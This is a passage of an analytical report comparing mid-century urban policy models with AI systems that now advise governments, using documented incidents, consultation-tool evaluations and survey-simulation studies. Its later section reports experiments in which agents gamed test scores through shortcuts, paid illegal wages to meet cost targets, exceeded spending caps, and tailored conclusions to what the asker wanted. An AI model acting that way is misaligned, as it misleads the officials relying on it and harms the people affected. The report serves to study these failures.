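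*Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (Rittel and Webber, 1973) argued that social problems are "wicked", unlike the "tame" problems that science developed to handle. Rittel and Webber wrote that a society with many competing values has no undisputable public good and no objective definition of equity, so it makes no sense to call a policy optimal without first imposing severe qualifications. Urban renewal, expressways and Urban Dynamics all support this argument, because people who agreed on every forecast could still have disagreed about the plan.

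The fire models also support them, though less obviously. A review that Szanton quotes attributed RAND's success partly to the department's "unambiguous objectives". But in the example with 20 companies, three reasonable aims led to three different allocations. The problem looked tame because the department had already settled on travel time.

If a formula predicts that callers will wait three minutes for the police and they wait eight, the prediction is wrong regardless of what people want from the police. Rittel and Webber's claim that policies cannot be "meaningfully correct or false" therefore goes too far if it extends to the predictions behind a policy.

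The historian Theodore Porter argues in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that quantification matters most where elites are weak, private negotiation is suspect and trust is scarce. In *Culture of Objectivity* (1996), he adds that unwritten expertise works best in close-knit groups, while explicit, impersonal rules suit a wider public. This explains why New York's police commanders wanted an allocation method they could defend to outsiders, and why San Francisco's planners hoped a simulation would restore their influence.

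The hospital study is the best counterexample to Porter's account, because a weak city government responded to outside pressure by ignoring the numbers. Urban Dynamics is another, since people in the White House read it even though it had almost no measurements behind it. Porter also explains the demand for numbers more than their accuracy. An agency that needs a figure to protect itself has some reason to avoid correcting it, but New York's police asked for a correction to their patrol-car model.

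## AI systems now used to advise governments

San Francisco's planners waited years for a simulation whose results few of them could have explained. In late 2026, an official can type a policy question into a chat program and get a fluent answer within a minute. The program counts as an AI policy advisor when officials use its analysis, forecast, simulation or draft to make a public decision. There are four main kinds of AI policy advisor.

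| Kind | What goes in | What comes out | What it aims at | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chat models | A question and any documents the official adds | An answer, summary or draft | Text that people or automated graders rate highly | Usually the official who asked |
| Tools that summarise evidence or draft rules | Public comments, studies or the topic of a rule | Themes and counts, a summary or a draft | The same, plus written instructions for the task | Policy staff, then lawyers and sometimes courts |
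| Simulated populations | Descriptions of people and a proposed policy | Invented replies | Text such people might plausibly write | Researchers, if they have real replies to compare |
| Prediction and optimisation tools | Call records, traffic and vehicle locations | Expected times or a suggested ambulance | Small forecasting errors or short journeys | Service managers, using their own records |

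All but the last kind usually run on the same large language models. Developers train these models to predict text and then to give answers that graders prefer. Government offices rarely train them further. DSIT, Britain's science and technology ministry, recorded in 2025 that its consultation tool used OpenAI's GPT-4o with written instructions and no extra training. The best models of late 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4o, so failures with older models are better evidence of how people checked the output than of how often a current model would make the same mistake.

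### Chat programs and a football ban

Most official use of chat programs is routine. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that Redbox, an in-house tool for summarising documents and drafting briefings, was used by 5,330 officials at its peak. The government stopped developing it once commercial products such as Microsoft Copilot offered much the same thing. In New York, at least one city agency and four mayoral offices reported using ChatGPT in 2025 for tasks such as drafting emails and thinking up interview questions, according to City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026).

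On 16 October 2025, the Safety Advisory Group in Birmingham, England, decided to exclude fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from their team's match against Aston Villa in the city on 6 November. The group relied mainly on advice from West Midlands Police, who had based it largely on disorder at the club's match in Amsterdam a year earlier. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) found that some of the police's key claims about Amsterdam came from a Copilot query, which seems to have been unauthorised.

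The police also told the group about an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, traced this error to Copilot in a letter to the home secretary, *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026). The police made other errors without AI. They wrote that 5,000 officers had been deployed in Amsterdam, a figure their chief constable later called a "professional assumption"; Dutch commanders told Cooke's inspectors the number was 1,200. They also claimed that Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into the river, when the only person known to have ended up in the water was a Maccabi fan.

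The ban would probably have gone ahead without Copilot. The fictitious match appeared only in a report for a meeting on 24 October, eight days after the decision. Some AI-generated claims were in a letter of 10 October, but the police already preferred to have no away fans, and the group's chair had written the day before to ask for a clearer rationale. The police also had credible intelligence that some local people were planning to arm themselves. Cooke blamed confirmation bias, and officers probably accepted Copilot's errors because they fitted what the force already believed.

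The false claims could still have mattered, because the group's chair had promised a completely fresh look at the issue on 24 October. Some of the material in that report had bypassed the force's intelligence unit, and the advisory group did not challenge it enough, although the events in Amsterdam were on public record. The chief constable told MPs on 6 January 2026 that the force did not use AI, corrected this six days later and has since resigned.

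### False references in official reports

In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired Deloitte to review the computer system that automates penalties for jobseekers. Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* (2025) gives the contract's value as A$439,000. The department agreed to let Deloitte use a ChatGPT-based tool to analyse the system's code. In a letter to the finance department, Deloitte (2025) said its staff had also used AI at the end of the project to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format citations. The final report, dated July 2025, cited academic works that did not exist.

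An academic noticed the errors and told a journalist, whose questions reached the department. In a letter of 2 September, Deloitte said staff had reviewed the AI output in line with company policy but had missed some mistakes. In Deloitte's *Apology* (2025), dated 14 October, its chief executive instead accepted that staff had not followed "appropriate review and oversight processes". The firm agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee.

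Deloitte said in its corrected *Statement of Assurance* (2025) that the changes did not affect its findings or recommendations. DEWR's web page for the review, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), records further corrections to the final report in February 2026. The false references were easy to catch by looking them up, but few outsiders could check the AI-assisted analysis of the code, which mattered more to the conclusions.

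South Africa's government made a similar mistake with its own draft AI policy, published on 10 April 2026. The draft called for "vigilant human oversight" of AI. DLA Piper's *Withdrawal of South Africa draft AI policy* (2026) reports that at least 10 per cent of its academic references were fictitious. The news site News24 discovered the problem, according to ITWeb (2026). The minister announced the draft's withdrawal on 26 April and made it formal in June.

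### New York's business chatbot

New York's MyCity chatbot, released in 2023 to explain local rules, advised business owners rather than officials, but it answered in the city's name. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), reporters who tested it in 2024 found that it told employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips and suggested that landlords could refuse tenants with housing vouchers. It also failed to give the correct minimum wage.

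The city improved some answers, apparently narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would answer, and warned users not to treat its replies as legal advice. That warning defeated much of the chatbot's purpose, since a shopkeeper asking whether a practice is legal wants an answer to rely on. Mayor Zohran Mamdani called the chatbot "functionally unusable" in January 2026, and the city had taken it down by 4 February.

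Mamdani put its cost at about half a million dollars. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* judged the larger MyCity project, which was meant to bring city services together online, to be poorly managed. That project had cost $100 million by then. The 2024 tests are good evidence that the city released a legal adviser without testing it on common questions, though they reveal little about what a current model could do if given the same rules.

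### Sorting replies to public consultations

The best-documented successes are British tools that sort the public's written comments on proposed policies. DSIT's tool, Consult, proposes a list of themes for each question, and policy staff edit the list. Consult then assigns each reply to one or more themes, and officials can check and change the results.

For a government-commissioned review of the water industry, Consult sorted more than 50,000 replies in about two hours for £240. Experts spent another 22 hours checking the results. In a later test on welfare reform, the typical check took 19 seconds. At that speed, experts could check about 4,200 replies in 22 hours, so those on the water review must have looked at only a sample.

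Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) reports the results of the welfare test, in which 125 people checked 87,738 replies. The evaluators measured agreement with an F1 score, which is 1 when two sets of themes match exactly and falls with each missing or extra theme. Consult scored 0.816 against a reviewer, while two reviewers scored 0.710 against each other. The evaluators, who had also built Consult, concluded that it was at least as good as a human process.

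The comparison gave Consult an unfair advantage, whatever the quality of its answers. All the reviewers saw Consult's themes before choosing their own, and where two people reviewed the same reply, each separately edited the same Consult answer. Two edited copies usually differ more from each other than from the original. Suppose Consult assigns themes A and B, one reviewer adds C and the other adds D. Consult scores 0.8 against each reviewer, but the reviewers score only 0.67 against each other.

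The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) includes a better test, in which the department's tool had to reproduce the work of people who had not seen its output. Google says the tool runs on its Gemini models.

| Task | Measure | People worked independently | People edited the tool's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding themes | Share of people's themes that the tool found | 75% | 90% |
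| Assigning replies to themes | F1 score | 0.75 | 0.93 |

The two tests used different questions, so the gaps do not measure exactly how much the tool's answers influenced people, but 0.75 is probably closer to the tool's unaided performance than 0.93. That is still a good result, because experts often disagree about themes too. Where the department had scores for pairs of human analysts, the tool generally agreed with people at least as well as they agreed with each other. Neither department found its tool less accurate for the demographic groups it examined.

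Mistakes in sorting individual replies may also have little effect on the overall results. In the welfare test, the reviewers' changes moved the common themes by an average of only half a place in the rankings. A missing theme is more serious, because no later step can count it. The transport department therefore has staff read a random sample of replies before they approve the list of themes. If 3 per cent of replies raise a concern, a sample of 100 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. For the same chance of finding a concern raised by one person in a thousand, staff would need to read about 3,000 replies.

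The transport tool had analysed 200,000 replies by the time of the evaluation. The department estimates that it saves 50 to 70 per cent of the cost and time of responding to a medium-sized consultation, and that using it for all of them could save £1.5 million to £4 million a year. Consult is at an earlier stage. The UK government's *Consult* (2026) says that demand exceeds capacity and that a full rollout across government is planned for 2027.

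### Drafting federal rules

In December 2025 the US Transportation Department showed staff how Google's Gemini could draft regulations. According to ProPublica, the presenter said the model could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The department's top lawyer later told colleagues that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that "we want good enough". One employee understood that staff would proofread the drafts.

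The sample document that Gemini produced seemed to lack the text of the rule. A current model could probably fix that if asked, but someone must still decide whether a pipeline standard is safe and lawful. The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 lawyers, so it had fewer people to make such decisions. A staff member told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule but had not yet published it.

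Courts can later check agencies' work, because federal rules must rest on reasoned decision-making. Former officials warn in SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) that judges may overturn rules associated with AI. This check works only if somebody sues, and a court can more easily strike down a badly reasoned rule than spot a technical mistake nobody has noticed.

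### Simulated members of the public

Analysts can also use a language model to simulate citizens. An analyst describes a person, such as a retired tenant with a bus pass, asks the model how that person would react to a fare increase, and repeats this for thousands of invented people. Documented use of this method by governments is rare. The nearest example is in DSIT's record for Consult, whose developers had a model invent people and write their replies to a consultation. The developers knew which themes they had put into the replies, so they could test whether Consult found them.

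That is a sensible use, because the invented replies only have to contain the right themes. Forecasts of public opinion are much harder to validate, because an analyst would need to compare the invented replies with those of real people, preferably on a policy that was not in the model's training data.

### Ambulances in New York

New York's Fire Department and Columbia University have worked together since 2019 and announced the next phase of their work in May 2026. Their earlier work improved operations. In December 2020 the department introduced new ambulance routing that cut transport time by 1 minute 24 seconds for roughly one in ten responses. The saving is substantial for those patients, though it averages about eight seconds across all responses. Later tools directed patients to hospitals with room during Covid surges and matched staffing at the emergency call centre to demand.

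In the new phase, the partners are developing tools to recommend which ambulance to send, and a "digital shadow", a live simulation of the ambulance service for trying out changes. The National Science Foundation is funding the simulation for five years from 2025. The dispatch tools were still under development when the partners announced them, so the time savings so far come from the earlier routing.

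Travel times are still hard to predict, as they were for the city's fire modellers in the 1970s. Researchers at NYU Tandon built a separate traffic simulation of part of Harlem because ordinary navigation software cannot reliably predict how fast an ambulance will travel when it passes red lights and depends on drivers to move aside. The department can check such predictions against its own journeys within days. It is harder to establish whether faster trips save lives, and Columbia's announcement reports only the time saved.

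### Official rules on checking

British officials must read an explanation of Consult before using it and check its output before putting it in a report. The transport department requires staff to review the list of themes, but a formal check of how the tool assigned replies to those themes is optional. Making that check optional is reasonable for routine consultations, given the test results, but riskier where the decision depends on a close count.

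These rules cover approved tools, so they would not have stopped West Midlands Police, where senior officers did not know that anyone had used Copilot. The Home Affairs Committee recommended that the government consider whether safety advisory groups need more guidance and resources to challenge the evidence they receive. Such challenges could catch a false claim whether a person or a program produced it.

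New York City has required its agencies to report their algorithmic tools every year for the past six years. City & State reports that one of these tools uses location and demographic data to help officials choose child welfare cases for review. In 2025 the City Council ordered the city to create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to assess the tools' risks, handle complaints and set mandatory standards. The office was supposed to open by June 2026, with a budget of $1.4 million for six employees, but in July City & State found no sign that it existed.

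## Which old failures recur in AI advisors

The West Midlands football ban shows that AI errors can reach official advice, but not how often this happens or under what conditions. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 help answer these questions because researchers can change one condition and hold the rest constant. Most used models weaker than the best of late 2026, so the failure rates they found may already be out of date. A government can probably learn more from what raised or lowered those rates.

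### High scores that miss the purpose

Chicago's spacing formula met the goal the planners set but did not account for neighbourhoods. An AI *agent*, a program that carries out a task in steps with little supervision, can also raise its score in ways nobody intended.

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents three kinds of prediction task, each with a shortcut. In one, the same people or devices appeared in both the training data and the public test. An agent could learn a general pattern or look up each one's earlier values, which raised the public score but was useless for new people or devices. A fire-risk model would have the same fault if it memorised which addresses had burned without learning why.

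Two of the tested models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, also judged the runs and on average classified 57 per cent of them as cheating. The rate ranged from 21 per cent for Kimi K2.5 to 76 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. An outside model that repeated the judging put the overall rate at nearly 60 per cent, so using tested models as judges seems to have made little difference. In half of the runs the agents were told only to raise the public score, so those that took the shortcut were partly doing as instructed. But a warning against such shortcuts lowered the rate only from 60 to 54 per cent. With the warning, GPT-5.4's rate fell by 24 points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose by 8. In most of the cheating runs, the agents named the shortcut or questioned the method in their own records. A test on hidden data exposed the false gains, but city modellers in the 1960s seldom had the data for this kind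 of validation.

Hard targets can lead agents to break the law. In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026), eight models set wages in a simulated economy while a cost target tightened every ten periods. The last target, 2,200 yuan, was below the legal minimum wage of 2,320. Five of the eight models paid the illegal wage, but none did when the target stayed the same. In 1974 Fire Commissioner O'Hagan bargained a demand for twelve closures down to eight, but an agent that treats its target as fixed cannot bargain this way.

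Harm can also build up from steps that are each allowed. *EAIR* (2026) describes 60 simulated business quarters with agents from ten models. An agent could approve a customer payment of up to $20 by itself, but total payments for the quarter could not exceed $40. The agents broke this cap in 48 quarters, and in 47 of those, several agents had made payments that were each within the rules. They met the service target 7.3 per cent of the time, under both mild and strong pressure. A city could make the same mistake by approving a series of small service cuts without adding them up.

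Pursuing a measure does not always lead to misconduct. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), agents running rival coffee roasters maximised income without a set target, and none traded with or messaged its rival. But the *BAITBENCH* agents also had no fixed score to reach, yet they misbehaved, so removing hard targets would not be enough.

### Answers that suit the person asking

O'Hagan reportedly had analysts rerun models when he disliked a result, and fire chiefs in other cities got a siting program rewritten to support sites they had already chosen. Language models have a similar weakness called *sycophancy*, a tendency to favour the answer a user seems to want.

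Marsh (2026), in *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, tested chatbot advice with emails from the offices of two German politicians, each asking for an evidence-based view of AI regulation. According to the reply to the centre-left office, the evidence favoured strong regulation, while the reply to the centre-right office concluded that it favoured caution. Both replies expressed medium confidence. Marsh attributes the reversal to the politician addressed, but the emails also expressed opposite worries about regulation, so the test cannot separate the effect of the politician's name from that of the worries. The test was also small, and similar changes sometimes made no difference.

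*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) describes a more careful experiment with Claude Code and Codex, two agents that write and run their own analysis programs. The agents used survey data to judge whether immigration reduces public support for social policy.

| Instruction | Claude Code runs that supported the hypothesis | Codex runs that supported it |
|---|---|---|
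| Neutral | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| You believe the hypothesis | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Select the defensible results that best fit the hypothesis | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

Stating a belief had little effect. The instruction to select favourable results reversed most of Claude Code's conclusions but barely changed its estimates. The share that significantly favoured the hypothesis rose only from 19 to 26 per cent. The instruction mainly changed how Claude Code reached a verdict. Twelve of the 20 plans had no rule for what would count as support, and at least ten of those twelve runs found support. A fire department could probably reduce this risk by deciding what result would justify a closure before it sees any results.

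The wording of a request can distort even a summary of finished results. In *Reporting Under Pressure*, Balani and Panda (2026) collected 480 AI reports on four sets of made-up results, 30 for each combination of results and instructions. When the results showed a real effect, a neutral request never led to a wrong conclusion, but a demand for brutal criticism did so in 29 of 30 reports. When the sample was too small to settle the question, a request to look for positive signs led to a wrong conclusion every time. Unexpectedly, most of these reports treated the inconclusive result as good evidence of no effect.

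None of the instructions led to a wrong conclusion when the results showed that a confounding factor explained the apparent effect. Recording known faults alongside the data may therefore give some protection. An AI model graded the reports, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

Human analysts can refuse, as Green and Kolesar did over one-officer patrol cars, and AI agents sometimes do too. Balani and Panda describe an experiment by Asher and colleagues in which two coding agents rejected a direct request for significant results as misconduct. The same agents searched for such results when the request described the search as a way to report uncertainty.

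It is unclear how common sycophancy is in policy work. *Stanford/CMU quantitative findings on LLM sycophancy* (2026), a summary of a study in *Science*, reports that in general advice, 11 models endorsed users' positions 49 per cent more often than people did. Anthropic, quoted by Willison (2026), found sycophancy in only 9 per cent of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. Users may not notice it. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which people trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased. A commissioner who pressures an analyst knows it, but someone who mentions a preference to a chat program may not realise that it can influence the answer.

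### Simulated residents compared with real ones

The best evidence for simulated respondents comes from Baltimore. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1 a demographic profile and 258 earlier answers for each of 1,271 residents. They had it predict each resident's answers to 22 new questions and registered the predictions before the 2026 survey began, so the model could not have memorised the results. They then compared the predictions with the answers of 1,161 residents.

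The researchers ranked the questions in several ways, for example by how much city and county residents differed. A correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The last column shows how well two random halves of the real respondents agreed.

| Questions ranked by | Simulation and survey | Two halves of the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.71 | 0.98 |
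| City–county difference | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Black–White difference | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Difference between full-time workers and the unemployed | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Variation in answers | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Conservative–liberal difference | 0.08 | 0.35 |

The city–county result is impressive given that the model had never seen these local questions. The result for unemployed residents, the closest of these groups to the poor, is harder to interpret because the real answers were noisy.

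A simulation can produce a good ranking and still give bad estimates. The simulated residents walked a few times a week, while the real average was closer to a few times a month. In the simulation, 64 per cent of residents had opened a window in the past day, compared with 37.5 per cent in the survey. The simulation also predicted that Black residents would keep windows open for less time than White residents, but the real difference was small and in the other direction. A city could use this simulation to choose survey questions, but it would be a poor basis for a pavement budget or a heatwave plan.

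Simulations do worse when they have less information about each person. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested four models on an American attitude survey and a survey of values in 63 countries, giving them only basic facts about each respondent, such as age, sex and education. On the American survey, no model predicted individuals' answers better than a table of the usual answers from people with the same characteristics. On the international survey, the models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the best simple method. Larger models were no more accurate than smaller ones.

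The models also made differences between groups two to four times too large. In the American survey, political leaning explained about 1.5 per cent of the variation in people's confidence in banks, but in the simulations it explained up to 67 per cent. If 55 per cent of tenants and 45 per cent of owners support a bus lane, tripling the gap turns 10 points into 30, and a council may see a conflict that hardly exists. San Francisco's housing model had a related fault, since it could treat the results of racial exclusion as Black households' preferences.

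*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared eight fairly small, openly available models with 843 Americans who had rated affordable housing two miles and an eighth of a mile from their homes. When the project was closer, owners' support fell by 0.285 points more than renters' on a four-point scale. The closest model, Qwen 2.5 14B, produced a gap of 0.242 points.

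That match hid several errors. The model understated the difference between owners and renters among Republicans and overstated it among Independents. Its answers typically varied only a tenth as much as real people's, and changing the question order shifted its result by 0.367, more than the effect it was supposed to measure. A planner who checked only the average would have trusted the model despite these errors. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) reports the same problem more generally. No tested model reproduced real people's combinations of answers as well as another human sample did.

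Accuracy also depends on the topic. *Emulating Public Opinion* (González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas, 2025) reports accuracy above 0.90 for questions about trust in a Chilean survey, but uneven results on other topics. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) reports that the best models improve substantially when researchers give them some real answers from the same survey. According to *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025), such data can correct population estimates, although individuals remain hard to predict.

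This kind of correction cannot add people the survey never reached. Each simulated Baltimore resident was based on a real respondent, so anyone the survey missed, like the lodgers in the clinic example, had no simulated counterpart.

### Whether officials catch the mistakes

People differ in how readily they follow wrong advice from an AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared West Point cadets with the general public on an identification task. When the AI was wrong on an easy item, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent. The gap suggests that results from the public may overstate how often trained staff follow wrong advice, although cadets are not policy officials.

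*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) supports this. Nine of the studies it reviewed found *automation bias*, which means relying too much on automated advice, and four did not. The evidence for the bias was much weaker when experts did a task from their own jobs. This fits the police analysts who checked the patrol-car model against their own records. The finding is less reassuring about officials who ask a chat program about something they do not know, as West Midlands Police did about a foreign football match.

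*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work and when they had a more favourable view of AI. If reviewers can accept an answer with one click but must fill in a form to reject it, more mistakes will therefore get through. OECD's *Future directions for BPA* also warns civil servants about selective adherence, which means following advice mainly when it fits what they already believe. Cooke's account of the football ban describes something very similar.

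Explanations are an uncertain remedy. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that fluent explanations make AI advice seem more credible, whether or not it is right. Cai and colleagues also found that when three models had to explain before choosing, between 21 and 35 per cent of their answers differed from those they gave without an explanation. The explanation an official reads may therefore not account for the answer the model would have given without one.

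Asking an agent to check itself did not help in *BAITBENCH*, where the cheating rate was 56 per cent with or without a requirement to judge the validity of each attempt. Requiring officials to write down their own judgement before seeing the AI's seems more promising, because it gives them something to compare with the advice, but none of these experiments isolates its effect. Marsh found that official guidance often calls for human oversight without specifying what a reviewer must do, so a reviewer could satisfy it by skimming and approving an answer.

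### Where the comparison with the old models weakens

AI advisors make it much cheaper to rerun an analysis. In Alizadeh and colleagues' study, 20 neutral Claude Code runs produced 1,058 estimates, while 20 human teams produced 342. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested agents on 221 tasks from 54 published papers and concluded that the agents were becoming reliable at rerunning established analyses. A residents' group that cannot afford its own model could now use an agent to produce a rival calculation within days.

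In a test by Alizadeh and colleagues, two AI agents reproduced a published study's figures exactly when they had its original code, but rarely without it. An agent may also vary the wrong things when it reruns a study. In *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026), a researcher asked Claude Code, with little guidance, to vary the key choices in an old study, and it mostly changed statistical details. A city would have to ask specifically how the results change if, for example, displaced tenants' losses are counted.

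Unlike a formula, a language model can use tenants' letters or a fire chief's report, and can point out that a goal is badly stated. But it does not reliably act on its own criticism, as the *BAITBENCH* agents showed. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), models often judged their own actions unethical after taking them to meet a target. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) reports that models systematically failed on policies with counter-intuitive effects. An AI may well mention induced traffic, because researchers have written about it for decades, but it may miss a surprising effect that nobody has described.

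Language models are harder to inspect than the old formulas. Anyone could check the square-root law by hand. But when Marsh had a model rate an argument for nuclear power, the argument scored 0.78 when attributed to a university institute and 0.58 when attributed to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which usually opposes nuclear power, and there was no formula to explain the difference. Having the AI write a short program for the calculation partly solves this, because engineers can check that program like any other.

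One model may also advise many governments, so that they all make the same mistake. If the errors of *n* forecasters have a correlation of *ρ*, the group is worth about this many independent forecasters:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), agents running on the same model had a correlation of 0.68, which makes ten of them equivalent to about 1.4 independent agents. A simulated market of ten was right 67.6 per cent of the time, no better than a single agent, which was right 70.2 per cent of the time. Asking one model ten times is therefore no substitute for averaging several different models, as Alonso wanted to do.

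Chicago's forecasting method also spread across the country, but this took years, and each region had its own travel surveys. A popular AI model can reach every planning office on the day of its release. The size of the danger is uncertain. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that any measure of excessive agreement among models depends on how researchers define independence and which models and questions they choose.

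### An AI asked which fire company to close

Suppose a city must close one of two fire companies and asks an AI which closure would affect response times least. Company A shares a firehouse with another company in a crowded, poor district that has 1,000 fires a year. Company B is the only company at its firehouse, in a quiet, richer district that has 100 fires a year. A crew from A's firehouse takes 2 minutes to reach a nearby fire, and a crew from the next firehouse takes 4. In B's district, the times are 3 and 5 minutes.

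As in the earlier example of a shared firehouse, each crowded company is out 30 per cent of the time. Closing one raises the share of time the firehouse is empty from 9 per cent to 60 per cent. Company B and the crews at the next firehouses are always free.

| | Close A | Close B |
|---|---|---|
| Added minutes per fire, if no company is ever busy | 0 | 2 |
| Added minutes per fire, counting busy companies | 1.02 | 2 |
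| Average travel time afterwards, in minutes | 3.2 | 5 |
| Total added minutes a year | 1,020 | 200 |

The AI could use any of the first three rows to defend closing A, even though closing B would cause only a fifth as much total delay. The city therefore needs more than a recommendation, and each item in this list would expose a mistake from the earlier cases.

| What the AI should report | Past error it would expose |
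|---|---|
| The best closure under several aims, including equal travel times and least total delay | Treating one aim as neutral when it steered closures towards crowded districts |
| Results with and without busy companies | Thinking a second company at a firehouse adds nothing |
| Losses the calculation leaves out, and the effects of other cuts | Missing the harm from smaller crews |
| Who lives in each affected area | Assuming that a formula without race has no racial effect |
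| Predicted travel times beside recorded ones, and fire losses after earlier closures | Checking one model only against another |
| How wrong an input must be to change the choice | Treating a small or uncertain difference as decisive |
| Every instruction and run, including discarded ones | Rerunning a model until the chief likes the answer |
| The data, the code and an answer from a different model or analyst | Leaving opponents unable to test the city's case |

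The sixth item is easy to calculate here. Closing B causes less total delay if the company left in A's firehouse would be out more than 19 per cent of the time. It is already out 30 per cent of the time, so that conclusion is fairly safe. Choosing to minimize total delay is still a political decision, because B's district would end up with the slower service.

The city should settle the aim of the calculation before it sees the results, and whoever puts the question to the AI should not mention which fire company they would prefer to close. Residents also need the data and code well before the closing date. The plaintiffs in *Towns v. Beame* had a two-day hearing, and an AI agent could now rerun the fire department's calculation under a different aim in that time. Even with an agent, the plaintiffs could not have told the judge how many deaths a minute's delay would cause, because nobody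 had measured that.
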